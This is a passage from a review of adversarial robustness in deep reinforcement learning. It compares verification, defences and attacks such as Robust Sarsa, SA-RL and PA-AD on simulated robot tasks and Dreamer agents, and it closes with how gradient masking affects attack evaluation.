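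Wendl and colleagues verify a trained agent with reachability analysis. Starting from an initial state, the software computes all actions the attacked policy might take, then uses the equations of motion to compute a set containing every state the system could be in next. It repeats this until the end of the episode. The sum of the worst rewards in each set is a lower bound on the return under any attack in the ball, including one that plans ahead. Unlike policy smoothing, this method doesn't need noise added to the observations for its guarantee.

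They tested this on a drone that moves vertically, a drone that moves in a plane, a pendulum and a navigation task with an obstacle. The actor had two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and the results cover five random seeds. The set-trained agents remained verifiable for perturbations up to nine times as large as the other methods allowed. They were also much quicker to verify. These are the times for the navigation task, in seconds:

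| Verification software | Ordinary DDPG | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 | 21 |
| JuliaReach | Failed | 4 |
| NNV | Failed | 1,903 |

Wendl and colleagues also trained agents against gradient attacks. These agents beat ordinary DDPG under the attack used in training, but not in verified performance. They conclude that adversarial training protects only against the attack it uses, but the evidence doesn't establish this. A low verified return may mean that a damaging attack exists, or just that the enclosure is loose, and set-based training has an advantage because it shrinks the same kind of set the verifier computes. Several other tools could also verify the set-trained agent, so the benefit isn't confined to zonotopes.

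Available verification software can't yet handle the MuJoCo robots. On Hopper, Wendl and colleagues could only test the agents by attacking them with random noise and MAD, which are weak compared with Robust Sarsa or a learned attacker. The proofs also apply only to the model of the machine, so they do not cover a real drone that differs from its equations of motion. One remedy Wendl and colleagues mention is to choose a model whose predicted sets contain all measurements from the real system, but those measurements may not include the behaviour that an attack would cause.

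### How PA-AD changed the results for SA-PPO

Sun and colleagues attacked SA-PPO agents with PA-AD, using the same budgets as for undefended agents. The average returns were:

| Task | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,705 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Walker2d | 4,487 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,632 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| Ant | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |

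On Walker2d, the defended agent appeared to keep 85% of its return in the 2020 tests, but only 65% under the later SA-RL attack and 23% under PA-AD. An undefended Walker2d agent still had a return of 804 under PA-AD, so the penalty added very little robustness on that task. On Ant, the defended robot walked fairly well under earlier attacks but moved backwards under later ones. The defence held up only on HalfCheetah, where the defended agent's return before any attack was little more than half of the ordinary agent's 7,117.

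### What robustness costs

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, measured this cost on the same four tasks. They compared ordinary training, which maximises the return without an attack, with robust training, which maximises the return against the strongest attacker the method can find. The last columns give the lowest average return under six kinds of perturbation: random noise, a critic-based attack, MAD, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD.

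| Task | Ordinary, no attack | Robust, no attack | Ordinary, worst | Robust, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 2,095 | 336 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | 1,709 | −3,107 | 1,648 |

The robust Ant loses only about 4% of its return under attack, but it had little to lose. By average return alone, ordinary training would be the better choice unless the strongest attack hit more than about 44% of episodes on Ant, 52% on Hopper and nearly three-quarters on the other two tasks. (Average return is a poor guide when a single fall is very costly.)

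The critic-based attack raised the robust Hopper agent's return from 2,101 to 3,156. A weak attack can help the agent if it relies on a misleading critic.

Li and colleagues argue that a policy can be robust without performing worse when there is no attack. Their theory allows the attacker only perturbations that leave the optimal action unchanged, and under this restriction the policy that is best without an attack is also best under attack. The assumption is reasonable for a video game, where "up" remains the right button over a range of ball positions. It is much stronger for a robot, because the best torques usually change at least slightly with every reading. The theorem therefore has little bearing on ordinary ε-ball attacks on Walker2d.

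The BARPO paper gives a more convincing explanation for the low returns. Training with or without an attacker tends to stop at policies that no small change would improve. Training against the strongest attacker creates many more of these stopping points, often at robust policies with poor returns. BARPO adjusts the attacker's strength during training, and the paper reports that it improves on ordinary robust training both with and without an attack.

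### A test with 2,328 attackers per agent

In September 2026, Andam and colleagues published a far larger search for weaknesses. They compared SA-PPO's penalty (SA), RADIAL and WocaR-RL, alone and in combination. They also tested three methods of their own, called RaC, which adjust the penalty's weight during training. RaC-SA and RaC-Radial raise it whenever the estimated loss under attack exceeds a chosen tolerance, and RaC-Mono raises it whenever the estimated worst-case return falls.

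All agents trained with PPO for two million steps. For each method and task, Andam and colleagues trained 432 Robust Sarsa attackers, 600 SA-RL attackers and 1,296 PA-AD attackers, using 776 combinations of settings with three seeds each. They evaluated each attack over 1,000 episodes, 50 for each of 20 seeds. The attacks on the agents in the table took about 33,000 hours of processor time. "Worst" is the lowest return across the three attacks, with the usual ℓ∞ budgets.

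| Defence | HalfCheetah: no attack | Worst | Hopper: no attack | Worst | Walker2d: no attack | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,555 | 1,129 | 6,129 | 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 | 4,802 | 2,276 | 1,074 | 5,763 | 3,866 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 | 4,028 | 3,487 | 859 | 3,114 | 543 |
| RADIAL + SA | 5,272 | 4,614 | 2,877 | 1,054 | 4,588 | 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 | 3,728 | 2,617 | 1,487 | 5,585 | 4,644 |
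| WocaR-RL | 5,666 | −89 | 3,317 | 596 | 6,403 | 185 |
| WocaR-RL + SA | 4,786 | 4,397 | 3,147 | 1,151 | 4,800 | 4,444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 | 4,670 | 2,782 | 1,157 | 4,434 | 1,603 |

Adding SA's penalty helped RADIAL and WocaR-RL on every task. The published WocaR-RL already includes a penalty on sensitivity, but Andam and colleagues removed it to test the worst-case critic separately. The critic alone offered almost no protection, but this result isn't evidence against the published method.

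They also claim to explain why the combinations work, by proving upper bounds on the loss that combine the SA penalty with the other method's objective. For WocaR-RL, this explains nothing, because the bound reduces to SA's original one. The WocaR-RL term equals minus the loss under attack, so the loss is bounded by twice SA's bound, minus the loss itself. Adding the loss to both sides and halving gives SA's bound.

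Robust Sarsa, the oldest of the three attacks and the one that needed the least computation, did the most damage to 13 of the 24 agents. SA-RL did the most damage to eight and PA-AD to only three, although PA-AD took two-thirds of the computing time. PA-AD is optimal in principle, so its training must often have failed to find the optimal attack, even with this many attempts.

Several choices also make the agents look safer than they may be. Andam and colleagues trained several agents for each method, attacked the promising ones and reported the one that did best under attack. They averaged scores with interquartile means, which leave out the worst quarter of episodes, so a robot could fall in a fifth of its episodes without affecting the average. On Walker2d, RaC-Radial averaged 4,849 under Robust Sarsa with a standard deviation of 2,002, which suggests that some episodes went very badly.

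The RaC tolerance isn't a guarantee either. With a tolerance of 20%, RaC-Radial lost 43% of its return on Hopper. For RaC-SA, if γ is 0.99, meeting that tolerance would require an average total variation distance below about 0.001, which hardly any useful policy could achieve. The penalty's weight may have risen to its preset maximum. That maximum was tuned, so the improvement over SA could come from a better choice of weight.

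### Agents with a learned world model

The robots discussed so far computed each action directly from the current readings. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four agents of the Dreamer family, which act on camera images and have a memory. This memory is a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises what the agent has seen and is updated with each image. The agent also learns a world model that predicts the next latent state, and trains its policy partly on imagined sequences from that model.

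The tests covered ten robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld and ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Both are simulators, as were the test environments in the other studies described here. For each of five objectives, Zhang, Tan and colleagues searched for perturbations with FGSM and with ten-step PGD, and averaged the results over 20 runs. They summarise the return at several ℓ∞ budgets in one score, where 1 means full performance at every budget. The table gives the scores of R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four agents, and how often each objective was the most damaging across all 80 agent-task pairs.

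| What the attacker tries to do | MetaWorld | Control Suite | Most damaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random noise | 0.87 | 0.82 | – |
| Change the action distribution | 0.59 | 0.35 | 12 |
| Make the actions more random | 0.47 | 0.38 | 28 |
| Lower the critic's value | 0.50 | 0.35 | 32 |
| Move the latent state | 0.60 | 0.39 | 4 |
| Contradict the world model's prediction | 0.65 | 0.42 | 4 |

An attacker who only pushes the action distribution away, as MAD does, would therefore have overestimated the robustness of most of these agents.

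It is surprising that lowering the value works, because the same idea barely affected Zhang and colleagues' PPO agent on Walker2d in 2020. *ARB4WM* suggests that a corrupted value makes the agent avoid useful actions, but a trained Dreamer agent doesn't use its critic to choose actions. A likelier explanation is that the policy and the critic read the same latent state, so an image that lowers the critic's value estimate also makes the policy choose worse actions.

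Zhang, Tan and colleagues varied when the attacker interfered on four Control Suite tasks. R2-Dreamer's average score was 0.58 when the attacker changed every image, 0.75 when the attack covered only the first half of the episode, and 0.81 when it covered only the second. Changing every second image gave 0.77, and changing every fourth gave 0.94. These averages include random noise as one of the perturbations. The researchers attribute the greater harm of early attacks mainly to errors that persist in the agent's memory. However, an agent without memory would also lose more reward by falling early, and they didn't test one.

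### Gradients that vanish

Another defence cleaned each image before the agent saw it, by compressing it as a JPEG, smoothing it with a median filter or adding noise. Compression and smoothing recovered part of the lost performance when the attacker ignored the defence, but much less when the attacker took it into account.

JPEG compression rounds numbers, so a tiny change to the image usually has no effect on the output, though a larger one can. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives an attacker no direction to search in. Attackers usually replace the gradient of the rounding step with an approximation, for example by treating compression as if it left the image unchanged. If a defence adds random noise, they average the gradient over many draws.

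Limiting torques can cause the same problem even without a defence. Suppose a network outputs 1.05 for the knee and the software clips this to the motor's limit of 1. The clipped torque has a zero gradient, even if a permitted perturbation could lower the network's output to 0.6. With a tanh output, 32-bit arithmetic rounds tanh(10) to exactly 1, and the computed gradient is again zero. In both cases, the attacker can instead compute the gradient of the network's output before clipping or tanh is applied.

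A few checks help to detect a search that has failed for this reason. Random noise should not do more harm than a gradient attack with the same budget. A very large budget should defeat almost any policy that depends on its readings. SA-RL doesn't use the victim's gradients, so if it does far more damage than an attack that does, the gradients may be useless. (The reverse proves little, since SA-RL often fails for reasons of its own.)

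Interval bounds do not depend on gradients, so they can sometimes show whether a zero gradient means that the attacker cannot change a torque. If the number entering the tanh is 10 and the bounds show that it stays between 9 and 11 for every permitted observation, the attacker effectively cannot change that torque. If the bounds run from −2 to 22, the zero gradient is not evidence of safety. The torque might fall as low as −0.96, though the bounds may be too loose to tell, so the tester has to search the ball of permitted observations without relying on that gradient.
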